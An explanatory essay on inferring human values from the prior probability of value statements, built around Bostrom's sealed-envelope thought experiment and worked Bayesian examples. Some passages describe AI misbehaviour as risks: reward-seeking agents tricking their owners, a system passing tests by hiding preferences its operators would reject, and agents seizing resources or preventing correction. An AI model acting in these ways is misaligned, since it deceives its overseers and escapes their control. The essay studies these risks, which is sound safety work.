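# Inferring human values from the prior probability of value statements

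## How could an AI guess values it has not been told?

In AI safety research, value learning aims to produce an agent that pursues what people want without being told explicitly what that is. The designers give the agent a pointer to the intended values, such as a document or a person, and the agent infers those values from evidence, much as it would infer any other fact about the world. The agent will usually have little evidence at first, so much depends on what it considers likely before seeing any.

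The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) illustrates the idea with a sealed envelope. Someone writes down a description of a set of values, seals it in an envelope, and then builds an agent with human-level general intelligence. The agent has one final goal, which it pursues for its own sake: "Maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope."

An agent that has not read a note describing its author's values can still guess what it says, using other human texts it may have come across and human behavior it may have observed. Bostrom offers three candidates for the contents: "minimize injustice and unnecessary suffering", "maximize returns to shareholders" and "cover all lakes with plastic shopping bags". He remarks that one needs no degree in psychology to expect either of the first two before the third. The agent needs to know almost nothing about this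 author except that they are human, because people who write out their values hardly ever mention covering lakes with bags.

Bostrom concedes that a realistic case would have no letter, so the agent would have to infer the values from things that hold them only implicitly, such as human brains. The envelope example simplifies the problem to one author, one text and one fact that the agent does not know.

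### Why nobody simply writes the values into the code

In anything much more complicated than noughts and crosses, an agent could meet too many situations for a designer to list the right action for each. The designer needs a general rule, usually a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the designer wants the agent to promote happiness. No programming language has a basic term for happiness, and defining it as "enjoyment" or "fulfilment" only introduces another word that needs defining. Bostrom points out that the definition must eventually be written in mathematical operators and memory addresses. He compares the task with vision. Seeing a pepper jar in a kitchen feels effortless because we don't notice the enormous computation behind it, and human values feel simple for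 the same reason. Direct coding might work for someone who cared only about the digits of pi. Bostrom thinks it is hopeless for any plausible human value, at least in a system meant to become superintelligent and act on its own.

Simple substitutes for human values have often failed, even in thought experiments. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a system to recognise positive emotion in faces, voices and body language, then build an intelligent system that produces as much of it as possible. Soares argues that the highest-scoring outcome is a vast number of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.) If the designers then insist on real humans, the system can drug them. If they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure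 centres of the brain directly. Each patch rules out one outcome, but the system then searches for the next best one because it is still maximising the same score. That score doesn't measure the other things people care about, so the system has no reason to keep those at acceptable levels.

Writing a formal criterion by hand for a cat in a video is close to impossible, but a system can learn to recognise cats from examples. Soares proposes taking the same indirect approach to values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, likewise says that the difficulty of coding values directly is the reason for proposals that agents learn them during their development, which he compares to how human children learn values.

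### A fixed goal and changing beliefs

An agent of this kind is a value learner. Its goal is fixed but indirectly specified, and evidence changes only its beliefs about the goal's content. The value criterion, the condition that a utility function must meet to count as the intended one, determines that content. For the agent with the envelope, the intended function is the one that the note describes.

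Bostrom observes that even this short criterion must refer to the note as it is at a particular time. Otherwise the agent might conclude that the best way to reach its goal is to replace the note with an easier one to satisfy, such as one that reads "for every integer there should be a larger integer."

There is also a philosophical reason to doubt that any system can learn a final goal, which Petersen (2020) sets out in *Machines learning values*. Learning means correcting oneself against some standard. If an agent revises its supposedly final goal because the goal fell short of a standard, then the standard was its final goal all along, and the goal it revised was only a means. Petersen traces arguments of this type back to Aristotle and Hume. Bostrom's design avoids the problem without refuting the argument, because the criterion never changes and the agent learns only what satisfies it.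 Petersen notes that this works only if the goal starts out sufficiently mysterious to the agent.

The contents of the envelope are also an ordinary matter of fact, so the agent can assign probabilities to them without first settling whether moral claims can be true or how anyone could know them. For example, it can estimate the probability that someone wrote that it should minimise injustice without deciding whether injustice really is bad.

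Unlike a value learner, an agent that maximises a reward signal has the signal itself as its goal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess agent with a utility function over the state of the board, which tries to reach a winning position, and a reward-maximising chess agent, which tries to make its sensors report the maximum reward. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, illustrates the same difference using an owner who calls certain actions "friendly". A reward learner gains by tricking the owner into repeating the word, but a value learner gains nothing, because a word obtained by a trick is worse evidence of what the owner values.

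The notes also compare the value learner to a person who wants to help a friend but does not know what she needs. The person acts on their best guess and tries to find out more. An artificial agent's best guess has to be expressed in numbers. Bostrom adapted the formal rule for acting on these numbers from Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), but an agent must already have the numbers to use the rule.

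### Putting numbers on the guess

A value description, such as each of Bostrom's three notes, states in words what an agent should pursue. A value hypothesis, such as "The envelope contains the lake note", is the claim that a particular value description, or the utility function it stands for, is the intended one.

The prior of a hypothesis is the probability the agent gives it before considering the evidence at hand. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is the probability the agent gives the hypothesis after considering the evidence.

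One respectable source of priors is a base rate, which is how often something occurs in a stated class of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of physicians who screen for a disease of known prevalence. If one person in a thousand has the disease, a doctor who knows nothing else about a patient can start with a probability of one in a thousand that the patient has it. For the envelope, the corresponding figure would be how often human statements of value resemble each candidate note, though such statements are much harder to count than patients.

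Bayes' rule connects the three probabilities. It is easiest to use in its odds form, which compares two hypotheses at a time and spares the agent from listing every other note that the envelope might hold. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* gives it in words that shorten to:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

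Suppose the agent's prior odds are 1000 to 1 for the injustice note over the lake note. It then discovers that the author has recently ordered an extraordinary quantity of plastic shopping bags, and it judges this discovery 50 times likelier if the author wrote the lake note than if the author wrote the injustice note. The likelihood ratio for injustice over lakes is therefore 1/50, and the posterior odds are 1000 × 1/50, or 20 to 1. (The numbers are invented; only the arithmetic matters.)

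The evidence clearly favours the lake note, but the agent still assigns the injustice note a far higher probability. That seems right, because people order shopping bags for many reasons and very few of them write manifestos about lakes. A second, independent discovery of equal strength would bring the odds for the injustice note to 20 × 1/50, or 2 to 5, making the lake note more probable.

### What the prior fails to separate

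In the example, the prior guards against the plastic bag note but not against the shareholder note. Bostrom rightly treats the shareholder and injustice notes as more likely than the plastic bag note, since people often write sentences like both. Yet few people would want a powerful agent to maximise returns to shareholders at the expense of everything else.

Adding the shareholder note to the calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the agent considers this note exactly as common as the injustice note, and the order of shopping bags is five times more likely under the shareholder note, perhaps because supermarket companies buy bags and their managers write about returns.

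| Note | Prior weight | Relative likelihood of the bag order | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice and suffering | 1000 | 1 | 20 |
| Returns to shareholders | 1000 | 5 | 100 |
| Lakes and bags | 1 | 50 | 1 |

The posterior weights are the products of the two middle columns, divided by 50 to keep them small. The injustice note still beats the lake note by 20 to 1, as before. But if these three were the only candidates, the shareholder note would now have a probability of about 83 per cent, even though the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that was not enough to convince the agent in the case of the lakes. When two hypotheses have equal priors, only the likelihood ratio separates them, so even a modest ratio is enough to favour one over the other.

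A base rate measures what people tend to write or do, so it is a fair guide to what a human author might have put in an envelope. It is a much poorer guide to which of those things would be good for an agent to carry out. Notes that call for revenge or conquest would also seem likely by this measure, since history has many examples.

A high prior for a value description also doesn't settle what the description means. A world without anyone in it could satisfy "Minimize injustice and unnecessary suffering", because it would contain no suffering. Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which the agent satisfies the words of a goal in a way that the people who wrote it never intended. One sentence in ordinary language can stand for many utility functions, and counting sentences does not determine how the agent should divide its confidence among them.

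### Understanding what people meant, and caring about it

One reply is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would immediately see that the author did not have an empty world in mind. Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence should easily come to understand human intentions, but he thinks the hard part is making it pursue the values in the way people intended. An AI could know exactly what its makers meant and be indifferent to it, because it is motivated by another interpretation of their words or is not motivated by the words at all.

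Soares uses an analogy to argue that a machine could understand what its designers intended without pursuing it. Natural selection made sex pleasurable only because it led to reproduction, but people who learn this keep the preferences they already had and do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Soares sees no reason why a machine should differ unless its designers purposefully build it to pursue what they intended.

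A prior over value statements can help an agent guess what humans value, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to act on the guess. An agent whose only final goal was to manufacture paperclips could work through the table above, reach the same 83 per cent and learn something true about the note's author, but it would still only make paperclips. The agent with the envelope acts on its guess only because Bostrom stipulated a goal that refers to the envelope. In practice somebody would have to build that connection, and Bostrom says that for safety it should ideally be in place before the system can fully represent human concepts or understand human intentions. He describes how to do this as an open question.

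Capable language models reopened the argument. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, considers whether prominent MIRI researchers, including Soares, should now think value alignment is easier than they once did, because GPT-4 appears to do what people ask and mostly keeps to moral limits. The essay states that it is not accusing MIRI of having expected AIs to lack an understanding of human values. This clarification matters because sensible answers from a language model are good evidence that it understands human values but weaker evidence that it is motivated by them. As Soares argued in 2015, a system that knows it is being observed and that its operators disapprove of its preferences may well pass every test, since passing is the only way out of the testing environment.

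Solving the problem of motivation would not solve the problem of choosing a prior. In an endnote, Bostrom lists a further difficulty for value learning: how to give the AI "sufficiently sensible initial beliefs". The beliefs must be sensible by the time the AI is strong enough to subvert its programmers' attempts to correct it.

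## How would the AI act while it is still unsure?

An agent can choose between actions without knowing which goal is right. It works out how well each action would turn out under each value hypothesis, weights the results by the probabilities of the hypotheses, and takes the action with the best average. Dewey formalized this as a rule that works for any initially unknown utility function, as long as the designers tell the agent what counts as evidence about it.

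Dewey's agent lives for a fixed number of cycles, and in each cycle it acts and then observes something. Before acting, it assigns a probability to every complete history that could follow, up to its last cycle. For each history, it uses the designers' account of evidence to assign each utility function a probability of being the right one, given everything that happens in that history. Because the agent weighs the utility functions using the evidence it would have by the end, it counts what an action would teach it as part of that action's value.

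### The rule, symbol by symbol

Bostrom restates Dewey's rule in terms of possible worlds, which makes it shorter. The expected utility of an action y is:

Σ_w P(w | E, y) × Σ_U U(w) × P(V(U) | w)

The agent performs whichever action makes this number largest. The symbols mean the following:

- y is an action the agent could take, such as opening the envelope.
- E is all the evidence the agent has when it decides.
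- w is a possible world, a complete way things could be, including what the note says.
- P(w | E, y) is the probability that w is the actual world, given the evidence and supposing that the agent does y.
- U is a candidate utility function, and U(w) is the number it gives to world w.
- V is the value criterion, and V(U) is the claim that U satisfies it (here, that the note describes U).
- P(V(U) | w) is the probability that this claim is true if w is the actual world.
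- Σ_w and Σ_U are instructions to add up the results over all worlds and all utility functions.

Bostrom writes V(U) where one might expect a plain U because only claims have probabilities, and a utility function by itself claims nothing.

In Bostrom's description, the agent considers one action and estimates how probable each world would be if it performed that action. For every world and every utility function, it estimates the probability that the function satisfies the criterion in that world and works out how much utility the function gives the world. It multiplies these three quantities and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. It repeats this for every other action and performs the one with the highest total, breaking ties arbitrarily. He calls the procedure "wildly computationally intractable". No real machine could consider every possible world separately, so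 an actual system would have to approximate the calculation.

This formula includes the prior over values without giving it a separate symbol. Before the agent opens the envelope, its prior largely determines how it divides P(w | E, y) between worlds where the note inside is about injustice and worlds where it is about lakes. Bostrom points out that if each world includes every fact that bears on values, P(V(U) | w) is 0 or 1. All the agent's doubt about its goal is then doubt about which world it is in. If the description of a world leaves something open, such as which utility function an ambiguous sentence stands for, the rest of the prior goes into P(V(U) | w). *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* represents the prior over utility functions explicitly as C(u), which the agent updates to a posterior as rewards come in.

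### Three notes and an unopened envelope

The formula is simple to use when there are only three possible notes. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.60 to the injustice note, 0.39 to the shareholder note and 0.01 to the lake note. It scores each outcome from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best it could do for the value in question. It can act on a guess immediately, or it can read the note first and then do what the note describes, which costs 5 per cent of whatever it could have achieved. (All of these figures are invented.)

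| Action | Score if the note is about injustice | Score if it is about shareholders | Score if it is about lakes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight injustice now | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.678 |
| Raise shareholder returns now | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Cover the lakes now | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Read the note first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The first expected score is 0.60 × 1 + 0.39 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0, and the others are calculated the same way. If the agent had to guess, it would fight injustice. Since it can read the note, it reads it instead of guessing. It would give up as much as 32 per cent of the achievable value to do so, because acting with certainty scores 1 and the best guess scores 0.678.

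Bostrom makes the same point without numbers. For almost any value the note might describe, the agent will serve that value better if it knows what the value is, so it has a strong reason to find out. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) traces the underlying result to I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower expected utility. This holds in the example because an agent that guesses must choose one action for all three notes, while an informed agent can choose the best action for each note and can always ignore what it has learned.

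Good's result holds only if getting the information does not lower the agent's score and the agent's choice does not change the probabilities of the facts it is asking about. The 5 per cent penalty for reading breaks the first condition, so the agent has to calculate whether reading is worthwhile. With probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01, fighting injustice immediately would score 0.95, the same as reading first. If the agent were any more confident in the injustice note, it would guess rather than read, whether or not that confidence was justified.

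The argument for reading also depends on the formula pairing each utility function with the worlds where the note describes it. Suppose the agent instead froze its present mixture of the three functions and judged every future by that mixture. After reading, it would fight injustice with probability 0.60, raise returns with probability 0.39 and cover lakes with probability 0.01. Under the frozen mixture, those actions score 0.678, 0.45 and 0.01, so the average is about 0.58, or 0.55 after subtracting the penalty for reading. Fighting injustice without reading scores 0.678, so the agent would leave the envelope shut even if there were no penalty.

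The AI may have more to learn after opening the envelope. London and Mohseni extend Good's result to agents that are getting clearer about what their own values involve. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange until they work out that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Neither had to learn a new fact about oranges. An agent that has read "minimize injustice and unnecessary suffering" would still have a lot to work out about what "unnecessary" means.

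### Why the agent would avoid burning its bridges

More intelligence and resources are useful for almost any goal. But while Bostrom's agent is still unsure what the envelope says, he argues that it wouldn't immediately turn the whole planet into computing hardware, provided it gives a sufficiently high probability to values that involve human welfare. Killing everyone could permanently destroy its ability to achieve its final goal.

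Even a small probability that the note involves human welfare is enough to make the agent read it before acting. Let q be this probability. Suppose that converting the planet immediately scores 1 if the note has nothing to do with people and 0 if it does, so its expected score is 1 − q. Reading the note first scores 0.95 either way, so the agent will read first whenever q is above 0.05.

Bostrom's condition is much harder to meet if the agent can never read the note. Suppose that leaving people alone scores 1 if the note involves their welfare and 0.1 if it doesn't. The agent then holds back only if q + 0.1 × (1 − q) is greater than 1 − q, which requires q to be above about 0.47. In the three-note example, the injustice note alone has a probability of 0.60, so the agent would hold back whether or not it could eventually read the note, but the margin is small if it never can. The threshold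 for holding back therefore depends on whether the agent expects to learn more.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) model a general version of this problem in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. The assistant begins with only a probability distribution over possible goals, and a human reveals the true goal at some later time that the assistant cannot influence. Turner and his colleagues compare the assistant to an Uber driver without a passenger, who should wait somewhere convenient for many possible customers. They prove that until the goal is revealed, the assistant does best by balancing the average reward it expects across the possible goals against its ability to achieve whichever goal turns out to be the true one.

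The trade-off takes a simple form when the human has the same chance p of revealing the goal at every step. While it waits, the assistant should act as if the reward for being in a state s were:

(1 − p) × (average reward of s) + p × (average of the best value achievable from s)

The averages are over the possible goals. If p is large, the assistant expects to learn the goal soon, so it mostly tries to keep its options open. If p is close to zero, it mostly tries to increase the average reward. If it never learns the goal, maximising that average is the best it can do. So an agent is cautious about irreversible acts partly because it expects to know more later.

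This only protects people while the agent is in doubt. If it opens the envelope and finds the lake note, it has no reason left to spare anything that gets in the way of the shopping bags. A less obvious problem, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge, is that an agent that wants to be able to pursue many goals wants power, and may prevent people who share its environment from correcting it.

### When utilities come in different units

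For convenience, the example has all three utility functions run from 0 to 1, although nothing in the notes requires this.

The unit of a utility function is arbitrary. If someone multiplies every number in the function by 1000, an agent with only that function will behave as before, because the order of its options stays the same. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, an article on combining utilities and moral theories, gives the example of Alice, who ranks coffee and tea, and Bob, who ranks beer and vodka. Their utility functions show how each of them ranks the drinks, but not whether Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's. Similarly, a note to the agent could fully describe what its author wants without supplying a unit.

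The unit matters once the agent averages several functions. Suppose the function for the lake note runs from 0 to 1000 and the agent cannot open the envelope. Covering the lakes then has an expected score of 0.01 × 1000, or 10, compared with 0.678 for fighting injustice. The agent therefore covers the lakes with shopping bags, even though it is 99 per cent sure that nobody asked for this.

If the agent can open the envelope, reading the note is still its best option, with a score of about 10.44. But it would now give up only 9 per cent of the achievable value to read it, down from 32 per cent before. Once it has read the note, the unit again stops mattering because only one function is left.

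Bostrom mentions this difficulty in an endnote, where he says that an agent should be able to compare and average the utilities of the different functions, and that this is problematic in general. The factor of 1000 is small compared with examples in moral philosophy. The essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gives the example of an "exponential utilitarianism" that multiplies the average utility of a population by two to the power of its size. With ten thousand people, the multiplier has more than three thousand digits, so the theory would determine what an agent does at almost any probability the agent might give it.

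The obvious remedy is to normalise the functions, which means putting them on a common scale before averaging them. The simplest way, which the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed for moral theories, sets the worst available outcome at 0 and the best at 1 for every function. In the example, this brings the score for covering the lakes back down to 0.01. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which reports work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, finds that this crude method has the best formal properties of the five it compares. For instance, listing the same policy twice doesn't change the result. However, the essay favours a scale that runs from the value of a random policy to the value of the best one, because letting the worst possible outcome affect how much a function counts may expose an agent to extortion.

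The article on statistical normalisation argues for equalising the variance, a measure of how widely a function's scores are spread, so that theories an agent considers equally probable have equal influence over its decisions. It calls this "equal say". In the example, dividing each function by its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) across the three immediate actions gives 1.51 for fighting injustice, 1.04 for raising returns and 0.02 for covering lakes, the same order as on the 0 to 1 scale. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* objects that the variance method can give different results when one divides a situation according to an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal.

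Whichever method the designers pick, they must also decide which options to apply it to. If the agent normalises separately for each decision, it can end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Normalising once across all the decisions it might face avoids these cycles, but requires some idea of how every possible option would score. The article concedes that a decision-maker will often have very little idea.

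In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) tried to avoid a common scale by having moral theories vote. They built small grid worlds based on trolley problems, which are dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In their "Nash voting", every theory gets the same budget of votes to use for or against actions, and the program weights its votes by the theory's probability. This removes the effect of the theories' different units, but the voting is tactical, so a theory with little at stake can have as much influence as one with a great deal at stake, and an action that is no theory's favourite can never win, even if it is the best compromise. Their other method computes each theory's real preferences and equalises the variance. This eased both problems but was more sensitive to the addition of irrelevant options. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility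 theorem suggests that trade-offs like these are unavoidable, because it shows that no deterministic voting system except a dictatorship can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options.

For a value learner, almost any of these methods would stop the lake note from dominating just because of its units, and that matters more than the method's elegance. But normalising would also give a note about the author's favourite colour of ink the same range as a note about suffering, although a mistake about suffering is surely worse. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests leaving most of the bargaining until people understand it better, and judging methods by how well they work in the meantime. This suits an agent that is already trying to keep its options open.

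### A million arbitrary goals

Normalising limits the influence of any one improbable goal, but not the number of such goals. Bostrom wants the agent to consider a wide class of utility functions so that at least one represents the intended values well, but a wide class will also contain many bad ones.

Suppose the AI's probability distribution over goals includes a million arbitrary ones, each with a probability of one in ten million. Together they have a probability of 0.1, and goals that involve human welfare share the other 0.9. The arbitrary goals hardly affect which final state of the world the AI prefers, because they largely cancel out. For example, one goal might be to cover the lakes and another to drain them. An action that perfectly served only one arbitrary goal would add just 0.0000001 to the expected score.

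The arbitrary goals don't cancel out when a step would help with nearly all of them. Suppose that seizing a large stock of resources would raise the score under every arbitrary goal by 0.5, because the agent could use the resources for whichever goal turned out to be right. The arbitrary goals have a combined probability of 0.1, so this adds 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, to the expected score of seizing the resources. If the seizure lowered the score under the human goals by an average of d, it would subtract 0.9 × d. The agent would go ahead if d were less than about 0.056. The arbitrary goals could therefore change the agent's decision if the harm to people looked small, but not if it looked serious.

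Mathematical work supports the idea that unrelated goals favour the same steps. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, keeping one's options open tends to be optimal for most reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) speculates that optimal agents that care about the long term would tend to seek nearly all available resources. It also notes that the result is limited because agents in the real world usually see only part of their environment, and even superhuman systems that learn their behaviour are rarely optimal in complicated settings.

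These results describe many possible agents with one goal each, whereas a value learner is a single agent that is unsure which of many goals is right. The trade-off that Turner and colleagues derived implies that the ability to pursue many goals is useful only if the agent expects to learn which one is right. If it never will, it has to maximise the average of the goals, and the average of a million conflicting goals barely favours any outcome over another. The agent could seize the resources, but the arbitrary goals would not support any particular way of using them.

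Badly chosen units are a greater risk for an agent that can't open the envelope than for one that expects to open it. The reverse is true of the arbitrary goals. Expecting to learn makes an agent both more cautious and more inclined to acquire resources.

Turner's earlier work on side effects shows that arbitrary goals can be useful if a designer handles them differently. The method gives an agent a set of randomly generated goals alongside its task, and penalises it for becoming either more or less able to achieve them. The agent still does its task, but it minimises irreversible changes. In one test environment, it should reach its destination without pushing a crate into a corner where it can't be retrieved. Bostrom's formula instead treats only a loss of ability as a harm, and counts a gain as a benefit.

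*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, just as a person who could get away with robbing a bank might still not do it. This is a fair objection to sweeping predictions about AI systems, but it is weaker against an agent that follows Bostrom's formula. People have many reasons not to rob banks, whereas in the formula a reason can count against a useful step only by lowering the step's score under some utility function that the agent considers probable enough.

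Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the idea may not predict much, because one can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. For example, a factory might well be the better investment for some goals and an observatory for others. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the kind Bostrom worries about.

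### The barge and the tugboats

Bostrom compares his agent to a barge pulled in different directions by several tugboats. Each tugboat is a hypothesis about the agent's final value, and its engine power is the probability of that hypothesis, which changes with the evidence. He expects the combined force to steer the barge towards learning more while avoiding "the shoals of irreversible destruction". Eventually the agent knows enough for a single tugboat to pull the barge straight to its destination.

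In the tugboat comparison, engine power can stand for probability alone only if all the utility functions are already on a common scale. In the formula, the influence of a hypothesis is its probability multiplied by the difference in utility between the available actions. When the lake function runs to 1000, its hypothesis therefore outweighs the other two, even though its probability is only 1 per cent.

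This approach copes better with the arbitrary goals, at least if there are very many of them and each has only a little influence. Goals that favour different actions then roughly cancel out. But if they all require the same intermediate step, their small influences add up, and the AI could take that step even if it conflicts with the more influential goals.

The comparison is most misleading about compromise. Two tugboats pulling north-east and north-west will move a barge north, but the formula picks the single action with the highest expected score instead of blending actions. If the agent split its effort equally between fighting injustice and raising shareholder returns, and its score was the average of the two, it would get 0.564, less than the 0.678 from fighting injustice alone. The shareholder note has a probability of 0.39 but no influence on what the agent does. A compromise wins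 only when one action scores well under several hypotheses, such as reading the note, which scores 0.95 under all three.

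## How could texts and behaviour supply the base rates?

The probabilities given so far for the three notes (0.60 for injustice, 0.39 for shareholders and 0.01 for lakes) are invented. To get real ones, a designer would have to list the candidate value descriptions, choose a reference class (the set of texts, authors or actions to count over), count, reserve some probability for descriptions that never appeared, and work out which utility function each description stands for. Every step involves a choice that the data do not determine, and some of these choices change which note is most probable.

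### What counts as one description

Suppose the list contains ten wordings of the injustice note, such as "reduce injustice and needless suffering" and "make the world fairer and less painful", but only one wording of the shareholder note. If the ten are equally common, the injustice note's 0.60 splits into ten hypotheses of 0.06 each. The shareholder note still has 0.39, so it becomes the most likely single hypothesis, although nobody's values have changed.

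An agent that adopted the likeliest hypothesis would now work for the shareholders. Following Dewey's rule avoids this as long as all ten wordings express the same utility function, because their ten contributions of 0.06 still add up to 0.60. This is a good reason for an agent to average over hypotheses instead of adopting only the likeliest one.

Averaging does not help if the list sets the probabilities. A designer with no counts might give each of the twelve entries (ten for injustice, one each for shareholders and lakes) the same probability. The injustice note would then have a probability of five-sixths, just because the designer thought of more ways to write it.

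The obvious remedy is to group descriptions by meaning and count the groups, but the designer then has to decide how similar two descriptions must be to share a group. "Care for the people close to you" and "care for everyone" seem similar. Psychologists call the corresponding values benevolence and universalism, and often combine them into one score. Nezlek warns against this in *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*. In data from the European Social Survey, people who endorsed universalism tended to have more favourable attitudes to immigrants, refugees and income equality. Benevolence was either unrelated to these attitudes or associated with less favourable ones. An agent that merged the two values into a single hypothesis could not represent this difference.

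A stricter test would group two wordings together only if an agent would act the same way under both. But to apply it, the designer must already know which utility function each wording stands for, and working that out is supposed to be the last step.

### Whose statements to count

The table gives invented counts for four goals in three kinds of text. The fourth goal, making as many paperclips as possible, is a stock example in writing about AI. It sounds harmless but could be disastrous if a powerful system pursued it.

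| Goal (invented counts per 1000 statements of purpose) | Charity mission statements | Company charters | Writing about AI goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice and suffering | 300 | 20 | 50 |
| Returns to shareholders | 2 | 400 | 20 |
| Paperclips | 0 | 1 | 200 |
| Lakes and bags | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The odds favour the injustice note over the shareholder note by 150 to 1 in the charity column, but favour the shareholder note by 20 to 1 in the company column, so the two sets of odds differ by a factor of 3000. In the earlier example, the order of shopping bags favoured the shareholder note over the injustice note by 5 to 1. An agent that used the wrong column would need about five independent pieces of evidence of that strength to correct its odds.

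The note's writer belongs to many classes, such as humans, company directors and people who write instructions for machines. Each class has its own base rate, and the counts do not show which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrower class resembles the writer more closely but has fewer members. The class that fits best, people who have sealed a note in an envelope for a powerful agent to carry out, has practically no members.

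The agent can avoid committing itself to one class by averaging over several:

P(note) = Σ P(author belongs to the class) × P(note | class)

Suppose the estimated probability is 0.2 that the author writes like a charity, 0.3 that they write like a company and 0.5 that they write like someone who discusses AI goals. The averages per 1000 statements are then 130 for shareholders, 100 for paperclips and 91 for injustice. Moving 0.1 of the probability from the company to the charity reverses the order, with injustice at 119, paperclips still at 100 and shareholders at 91.

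The choice of class makes little difference to the lake note, which never gets above one in a thousand whichever weights the agent uses.

### Mentioning a goal without wanting it

The paperclip goal scores so high in the last column because people who write about AI keep warning against it. Philosophers distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. "Paris is crowded" uses the name of the city, while "'Paris' has five letters" only mentions it. Likewise, an author uses a value statement to propose it as something to pursue, but can also mention it to quote it, mock it or argue against it. The single appearance of the lake note is also a mention, by somebody repeating Bostrom's example of a thing nobody would write.

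Programs that collect facts from text have a similar difficulty. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims about the world. It learned 327 times that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 times that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. The second claim could come from a text that was wrong or fantastical, or from a sentence that denied it. Knext can also learn from the idiom "when pigs fly" that pigs may fly. Often-copied texts, such as song lyrics, also inflate the counts.

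Suppose someone reads the 200 paperclip statements and finds that 199 are warnings or thought experiments. Removing them lowers the count to 1, which is much better, but it also discards useful evidence, because a person who warns against turning the world into paperclips reveals a good deal about what they value. A better method would treat the warning as evidence against the paperclip goal, but this requires judging why the author wrote each passage, which is much harder than searching for a phrase.

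Even when an author uses a statement, it may not express the author's own values. A charity writes its mission statement partly to attract donors, and a company's lawyers may have drafted its charter.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The base rate of a value could mean how often people write about it, say they hold it when asked, act on it, or would endorse it after reflection. These rates can differ even for the same person. A man might often post about politics, say in a survey that his family matters most, spend his evenings at work, and decide on reflection that he should have spent them at home.

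To guess what is in the envelope, the agent mainly needs the first quantity. When there is no letter, reflective endorsement seems closest to what the designers want. It is also the hardest of the four to observe, so the agent would have to estimate it from the other three.

### What people leave unwritten

Gordon and Van Durme use the term reporting bias for the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They compared phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text with familiar facts. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "hugged" 0.6 million times. "Inhaled" appeared almost six times as often as "exhaled", and writers described people as late 15 times as often as on time. They mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, though the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

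Gordon and Van Durme attribute this to two habits of good communicators, who leave out what the audience already knows and concentrate on what will interest it. People mention a man with one leg but not a man with two. For values, the effect of the first habit is roughly:

frequency in text = share of people who hold the value × how often its holders write it down

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 99 per cent of people want breathable air, but only one in 10,000 of them ever writes this down. Another 1 per cent want their local football club to win the league, and one in ten of them writes about it. The football club would then appear about ten times as often as the air. However, Gordon and Van Durme also suggest that people are more likely to report things they care about, even unsurprising ones, which would raise the counts for important values. Researchers therefore cannot correct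 the counts by assuming that every important value is under-reported.

The bias is less of a problem for predicting the note in the envelope. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a program for analysing sentences needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", not on how often cats meow. An agent guessing at a text needs much the same kind of data. But whoever wrote the injustice note probably didn't add "and keep everyone alive", for the same reason that nobody mentions the second leg. An agent could therefore predict the note's wording perfectly and still miss the condition that rules out an empty world.

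A designer can recover some of the missing information from what sentences presuppose or imply. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that crashes often hurt people. A similar approach should work for values if the designer collects apologies, complaints and condolences. For example, hardly anyone writes that they value not treading on other people's feet, but many people apologise when they tread on someone's foot.

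A higher count also doesn't always indicate a better claim. Researchers had 480 of Knext's claims rated, and those the program had found at least twice got better ratings than those it had found only once. Beyond two appearances, the average rating stayed about the same however often a claim appeared. If the same is true of value statements, counts could help to weed out oddities such as the lake note, but they would be a poor guide to which of two common statements deserves more confidence.

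### What people say when someone asks

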